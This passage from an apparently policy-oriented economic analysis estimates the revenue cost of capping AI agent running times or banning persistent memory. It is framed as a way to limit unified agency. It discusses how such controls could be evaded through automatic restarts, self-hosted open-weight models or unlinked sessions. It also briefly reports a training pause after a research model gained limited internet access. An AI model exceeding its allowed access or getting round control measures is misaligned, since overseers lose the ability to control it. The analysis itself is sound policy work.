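Pooled learning would be enough for much of the revenue that AI companies earn now, because customers keep switching to whichever model is best, and the company with the most users would have the most experience to train on. But an agent that replaces an employee valued for knowing one workplace must learn about that workplace. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes a business model that also requires this kind of learning. A programmer can now switch from Codex to Claude Code mid-project without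 losing anything. If an agent improved with every session, switching would mean training a replacement, so the seller could charge much more.

Notes may not give sellers this advantage. When Tablan and colleagues gave each of their two models the other's notes, Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Sonnet's by nearly 7. A customer who owned such notes could take most of the agent's experience to a rival seller. Learning stored in the weights would be much harder to move, but it would also cost more to provide. Computers run a model efficiently only when they serve many requests at once, more than 2,400 in Patel's example. A large company with its own version could generate that many. A single user with a personal version might pay more than 100 times as much for the same computing, unless the personal part were a small add-on to a shared model.

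| Type of learning | Whose experience | Commercial value | Under a ban on persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | One session's | Better work on the current job | Allowed |
| Stored notes | One agent's or one customer's | Less repeated explanation, but notes can move to a rival | Blocked, unless the rule exempts ordinary documents |
| Weights for one customer | One customer's | Closest to an experienced employee, and hard to replace | Blocked |
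| Pooled retraining | All customers' | A better model for everyone | Depends on the wording |

The last row is difficult because pooled retraining carries learned skill from one session to later ones, but so does every new model that a company trains partly on its customers' past sessions. Anyone who wanted to allow a release every five months but ban one every five hours would need a reason to treat them differently. If the aim is to prevent unified agency, there may be no such reason, since neither schedule gives any single agent a continuing goal or a history of its own.

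In December 2025 Patel described an arrangement that would be harder to judge, in which specialised agents would do different jobs and return what they learned to a central "hive mind" model. The central model could accumulate experience from all of them for years, even if each agent was short-lived.

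## What a cap on agent horizons would cost

A one-hour limit on running time would cost Anthropic and OpenAI roughly 2 percent of their current revenue, and a ban on persistence would cost them roughly 4 percent. These estimates rest largely on assumptions, because no company publishes revenue by how long its agents run. If agents replace large numbers of employees by 2030, the time limit could cost AI companies about 10 percent of their revenue, and the ban about 25 percent.

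### The cases side by side

A cap on running time does most damage where runs are long and the work is hard to split.

| Work | Who pays, and for what | Typical running time | Is persistence necessary? | Can agents split the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Programmers, for a monthly plan | About a second | No | No need |
| Supervised coding | Programmers and employers, for plans or tokens | Under a minute for most turns, over 40 minutes for one in a thousand | Useful, but code and notes supply much of it | Yes |
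| Delegated coding project | Employers, mainly for tokens | An hour or more per run, days or weeks per project | Through files | Yes, with good tests |
| Research report | Subscribers, or developers at about $1–7 a report | 5–60 minutes | No | Yes, unless each finding decides the next search |
| Customer service | Businesses, at about $1–1.50 per resolved case | Minutes (assumed) | Only the customer's record | Already one run or more per case |
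| Routine office events, such as reordering stock | Businesses, per action or by licence | Minutes (assumed) | Only company records | Already one run per event |
| Running a small shop | Almost nobody yet | Weeks or months | Yes | Partly |
| A whole remote job | Employers, at a share of the salary (forecast) | Days or weeks (forecast) | Probably, to learn the workplace | Only if the employer redesigns the job |

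Most of today's agent revenue probably comes from runs that finish within an hour, while the largest forecasts depend on the last row.

The number of runs a cap would interrupt also depends on whether it counts turns or sessions. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examines 4,782 sessions with a coding agent in a code editor. Just over half contained a single message from the programmer, and only one in ten had more than about eight. In the traces that *TraceLab* (2026) analyses, the average session had more than nine requests, and the longest 1% had at least 137. The figures may differ because the users do, but a few very long sessions can also raise an average well above what is typical.

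A one-hour cap on sessions would stop a programmer who keeps one conversation open all afternoon, at least until they opened a new one, but a one-hour cap on turns would hardly affect them. The estimates below measure the length of each turn, from when an agent begins work until it finishes or hands control to a person.

### How to add up the loss

For each product line, let *R* be its revenue, *s* the share of its value that comes from work beyond the cap, and *q* the part of that work that customers could recover by splitting it or returning it to a person. If *C* is the added cost of running things this way, the total is

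Loss = Σ R·s·(1 − q) + C

A product might earn $10 billion, with 20 percent of its value coming from runs longer than the cap. If customers can recover three-quarters of that work, the seller loses $10 billion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $0.5 billion.

*C* depends mostly on whether a person has to restart the agent. Suppose an hour of agent work costs $5 in tokens, about the price of the 100-action run in the coding estimate. After each stop, the agent reads 100,000 tokens of notes and code to resume the task, which costs $0.40 at Opus 5.5 prices. A one-hour cap therefore adds 8 percent to the bill. If a person also has to spend five minutes at every stop, at an assumed $60 an hour, that adds another $5 and roughly doubles the original cost.

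Customers would bear these costs, and AI companies would collect the extra token charges. The tables below therefore leave out *C* and show only lost revenue.

An agent that can track its time would make restarts easier, because it could write its notes before the harness cuts it off. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can keep to a requested running time. When asked to take 20 minutes on each of two hard science questions, GPT-6 Astra took between 20.1 and 20.3. Fable 5.1 stopped within two minutes, which would still satisfy a cap. But when asked to take 75 seconds on another question, Fable took nearly four minutes in one harness and 15 minutes in another. These questions came from a set chosen because Fable had missed a request, so they make it look worse at this than it is. The results still suggest that the harness, not the model, should enforce any limit.

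### Late 2026

Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest annualized revenue figures add up to $131 billion, of which OpenAI accounts for $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI revised its figure down from about $70 billion, partly because of different accounting treatment.

Menlo Ventures' estimate of $24 billion for Claude Code and Codex is the only outside figure for a product line. The rest of the split is assumed: $25 billion from coding products that other companies build on the models, $32 billion from other business agents, and $50 billion from chat, consumer subscriptions and advertising. The table gives low, middle and high values for each share. "High" values are those that make the loss larger, so the high case combines the largest *s* with the smallest *q*.

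| Input (low / middle / high loss) | Coding agents | Other business agents | Chat and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $49 billion ($24 billion sourced, rest assumed) | $32 billion (assumed) | $50 billion (assumed) |
| Value from runs over one hour | 4 / 17 / 35% (from the coding estimate) | 2 / 10 / 30% (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| Value from runs over eight hours | 1 / 5 / 15% (assumed) | 0.5 / 3 / 10% (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
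| Value from runs over five days | 0 / 0.5 / 3% (assumed) | 0 / 0.5 / 3% (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| Recoverable under a time cap | 95 / 80 / 50% (assumed) | 90 / 70 / 40% (assumed) | Not relevant |
| Value that needs persistence | 5 / 15 / 40% (assumed) | 5 / 20 / 50% (assumed) | 2 / 5 / 20% (assumed) |
| Recoverable under a persistence ban | 90 / 75 / 50% (assumed) | 80 / 60 / 40% (assumed) | 90 / 75 / 50% (assumed) |

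The five-day shares are tiny because even OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes project would fit within 120 hours. Coding has the highest recoverable share because tests and version histories help a new session continue the work.

| Rule | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour cap | $0.2 billion | $2.6 billion (2%) | $14.3 billion (11%) |
| Eight-hour cap | Under $0.1 billion | $0.8 billion (0.6%) | $5.6 billion (4%) |
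| Five-day cap | $0 | $0.1 billion | $1.3 billion (1%) |
| Ban on persistence | $0.7 billion | $5.0 billion (4%) | $24.4 billion (19%) |

Under the one-hour cap, the estimated loss depends most on the share of coding agents' long work that can be recovered. Lowering that share from 95 to 50 percent, with every other input at its middle value, raises the loss from $1.4 billion to $5.1 billion. The share of coding value that comes from long runs matters nearly as much, moving the loss between $1.4 billion and $4.4 billion.

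The added running costs could exceed the lost revenue. In the middle case, customers split about $8.9 billion of long work into shorter runs. Restarting the runs automatically would cost them about $0.7 billion, but having a person step in at every stop would cost $8.9 billion. Many customers would give up the work at that cost, and AI companies would lose the revenue from it. With an eight-hour cap, having a person step in at every stop would cost only about $0.3 billion.

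The estimated cost of the persistence ban depends more on the ban's wording than on any number in the table. The estimate assumes a narrow rule, under which an agent may not read memories or notes that an earlier session stored for it but may read code, customer records and documents that people also use. A broader rule might stop agents from reading code that an earlier agent wrote. If that destroyed half the value of coding agents, the loss from coding alone would be $24.5 billion.

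Reusable instructions are hard to classify even under the narrow rule. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that 26.6 percent of weekly users invoked a "skill" in June, up from 5.4 percent at the start of March. A skill is a folder of instructions and tools for a recurring task, such as a team's rules for drawing charts. It resembles an office manual if a person wrote it, but is much closer to learned experience if the agent wrote it after making mistakes, even if the files are identical. Some skills come preinstalled, so the 26.6 percent overstates how many users rely on skills they built up themselves.

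### 2030, if agents replace staff

The 2030 estimate is $800 billion. It uses the middle case from the wage calculation, in which AI does 15 percent of $30 trillion of work and model makers earn $450 billion from it. It then adds $150 billion from agents that assist staff and $200 billion from chat and advertising. OpenAI's own forecast accounts for $100 billion of the chat and advertising figure, and the other amounts are assumed.

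Even if Anthropic and OpenAI earned all of that total, their combined revenue would have to grow 57 percent a year to reach it in four years. It has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI (2026) finds that it more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from an annualized $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. The assumption about jobs is harder to meet. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates that about $20 trillion of work is exposed to AI and that only about 1 percent of it, or $200 billion, flows through agents. The middle case needs $4.5 trillion.

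Agents that replace staff would probably depend more on long runs than today's agents do. Their work would also be harder to split into shorter runs, because their main attraction is that the employer doesn't have to redesign the job, and the person who could have taken work back may have left. All the values in this table are assumed.

| Agents that replace staff | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
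| Value from runs over one hour | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Value from runs over eight hours | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Value from runs over five days | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| Recoverable under a time cap | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Value that needs persistence | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Recoverable under a persistence ban | 70% | 30% | 10% |

Agents that assist staff keep the values for coding agents in 2026, and chat keeps its old values too.

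| Rule | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour cap | $5 billion (0.6%) | $77 billion (10%) | $314 billion (39%) |
| Eight-hour cap | $2 billion (0.3%) | $38 billion (5%) | $227 billion (28%) |
| Five-day cap | $0.5 billion (0.1%) | $15 billion (2%) | $146 billion (18%) |
| Ban on persistence | $28 billion (4%) | $197 billion (25%) | $415 billion (52%) |

The estimated loss now depends most on how much staff agents replace. The wage calculation gave a range of $120 billion to $2.2 trillion for model makers' revenue. With the other inputs at their middle values, the one-hour cap would cost $24 billion at the bottom of that range and $357 billion at the top. Varying the share of long runs from 10 to 80 percent raises the loss only from $23 billion to $149 billion.

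The large persistence loss depends on Patel being right about learning on the job. If written records can replace most of that learning, the low case is closer to the truth.

Economists don't think replacement on this scale is the most likely outcome. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they give an average probability of 14 percent to a 2030 scenario with very rapid progress. That scenario includes AI at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots that can run autonomous factories. The $450 billion doesn't require that much progress, so the probability of replacement on this scale may be higher than 14 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and about a tenth of a point to unemployment.

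If staff replacement has a 14 percent chance and revenue otherwise stays as it is now, the expected loss from a one-hour cap is 0.14 × 77 + 0.86 × 2.6, or about $13 billion a year. More than four-fifths of that comes from the replacement scenario. Someone who considers large-scale replacement nearly certain will therefore expect a cap to cost far more than someone who doubts it will, even if they agree about how agents work.

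RAND, a policy research organisation, provides the closest published comparison. It contrasts a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where fully autonomous AI can replace them, and finds that the Agent World economy is three times larger by 2045. To reach that gap in 20 years, the Agent World economy would have to gain about 5.6 percent on the Tool World economy each year. But a horizon cap would not create Tool World, because an agent could still replace a claims clerk by handling each claim in a separate ten-minute run. RAND's scenario also assumes that developers solve the safety problems of autonomous AI, which they have not yet done.

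### Usage limits as a natural experiment

No government has imposed a horizon cap, but the usage limits that annoyed Claude Code and Perplexity subscribers offer a rough comparison. Those limits apply to tokens or computing, though, so ten agents that each work for six minutes can use as much of an allowance as one that works for an hour.

Customers can also pay to exceed most of these limits, and Sacra counts such payments among Anthropic's sources of growth, so a usage limit can raise a company's revenue. Customers could not pay to exceed a horizon cap, so an estimate based on the experience with usage limits would probably understate what a cap would cost.

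OpenAI's staff have no quantity limits on their AI use, so they are a rough comparison group. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week in June, nearly 29 percent of them had five or more Codex agents running at once at some point, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee's turns totaled 2.5 hours of running time. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which requires running about three agents at once around the clock, or more during a shorter day.

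So heavy users seem to run more agents in parallel when limits are removed. That is mildly reassuring about the cost of a time cap, because short turns could add up to a similar total. Two hundred 20-minute turns would come to nearly the same 71 hours as three agents that never stop. But the totals don't show how long each turn lasted, and they leave out scripted runs. OpenAI's staff are also unusually skilled with agents and have colleagues who can help them.

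Budgets also limit how much companies use agents. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, described by Axios, 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. Some of these companies would reduce their agents' work even without a cap, so that lost revenue shouldn't be counted as a cost of the cap.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reports that access would return on July 1.

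Anthropic's revenue still grew 144 percent in that quarter, to $11.6 billion, but this growth is very little help in estimating what the withdrawal cost. Losing 5 percent of revenue for the 18 remaining days of June would have cost Anthropic about $0.11 billion, or 1 percent of the quarter's revenue, which is too small to detect while revenue is more than doubling.

Customers also had little time to come to depend on the models, because the shutdown order came three days after their launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A company that had spent a year building its accounting around an agent that works for a week at a time would suffer much more from losing it.

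The withdrawal also differs from a horizon cap because it limited how skilled a model customers could use, not how long they could run it. Customers could still run an older Claude model for as long as before, whereas a cap would leave the best model available but stop its longest runs. The episode is better evidence about enforcement. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and could announce the shutdown the same day because it or its partners control the computers that run the models. But switching off a model is much simpler than measuring how long each customer's agents have been running.

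### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then flat through October and November, but the timing alone does not show that the pause was the cause.

The timing is probably a coincidence. The pause stopped research but left products on sale, so it could affect revenue only later, by delaying a better model. It lasted only 11 days, and the insiders Landymore cites blamed GPT-6.2 instead.

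The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced training for 11 days without an obvious immediate loss. If a developer's lead over free models lasts about six months, the pause uses up 6 percent of it. A permanent cap on research agents, by contrast, might slow every project a little for years, and rivals not under the same rule would keep gaining.

### Slower research and lost customers

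A small delay in research could cost more than the direct loss from a one-hour cap, which is $2.6 billion in the middle case. Suppose Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would otherwise grow 50 percent a year, and all of that growth depends on better models. A one-month delay would then leave revenue 3.3 percent lower than it would have been, or $4.4 billion a year at today's revenue.

Nobody knows how much a cap would delay research. According to Johnston and colleagues, OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If most of that increase comes from many agents working in parallel, a time cap would do limited harm. It would do more harm to research that needs one agent to follow a difficult experiment for days. A regulator could exempt research inside AI companies, but the agents used there probably run longest, so the cap would not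 cover some of the strongest candidates for unified agency.

Buyers could also move to suppliers the cap doesn't cover. Sacra says companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models come out. Its example is Spellbook, a contract-review company that moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. A customer that leaves because of a cap may move its short jobs as well as its long ones. If customers that supply 5 percent of coding and business agent revenue left, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose about $4.1 billion.

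Open-weight models make a cap easier to get around, because a company can run such a model on its own computers with a harness that never stops. Long-running agents would then still exist, and the cap would change only who is paid for them.

Even customers who stay could easily avoid a cap. When a customer's own harness runs the loop, Anthropic can't reliably link the requests into sessions. To enforce a cap there, it would need a new way to link them or have to trust customers to report how long their agents run.

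The revenue figures don't include what customers would lose. If a cap prevented a $3 research report that would have saved $240 of a specialist's time, the seller would lose $3 in revenue and the buyer would lose up to $237 in net savings. The loss to the economy could be many times larger than the loss to AI companies.

### Savings from stopping more often

A forced stop gives a person or program a chance to catch a mistake. Long and complex jobs may need this most, because people supervise them less. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex.

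The savings in tokens alone would not pay for human checks. Suppose a ten-hour overnight run costs $5 an hour, and one run in ten goes wrong in its first hour and accomplishes nothing afterwards. Stopping a failed run after that hour saves $45, which averages $4.50 across all runs. Nine five-minute checks per run cost $45, so they are worthwhile only if they also prevent more than about $40 of damage per run on average.

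That may be true for an agent that can delete a customer database or send payments, but it almost certainly isn't for one drafting a summary. Claude rated only 0.8 percent of the actions in Anthropic's sample as irreversible, which suggests that a rule aimed at those actions could prevent much of the damage and cost less than stopping the agent every hour. Automatic tests would cost even less, but a developer can run them during a long job without any cap.

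### Cheap restarts and the purpose of a cap

The estimated cost of a one-hour cap is low mainly because customers can recover so much of the long work (a high *q*). In software, they usually do this by restarting the agent from its notes. But if a chain of these runs still amounts to one agent, a high *q* also means the cap has failed at its purpose.

Returning the work to a person would break the continuity. Giving each part to an agent that never sees the overall goal, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, might also break it. Both are harder to arrange than a restart. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on processes inside a single run might still value the interruption, but would probably want a cap much shorter than an hour.

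A regulator could close the gap by forbidding new runs from continuing the goals of old ones, which would eliminate most of the recovery. If *q* fell to zero and the other middle values stayed the same, a one-hour cap would cost $11.5 billion a year now (9 percent of revenue) and $206 billion in the 2030 scenario (26 percent).
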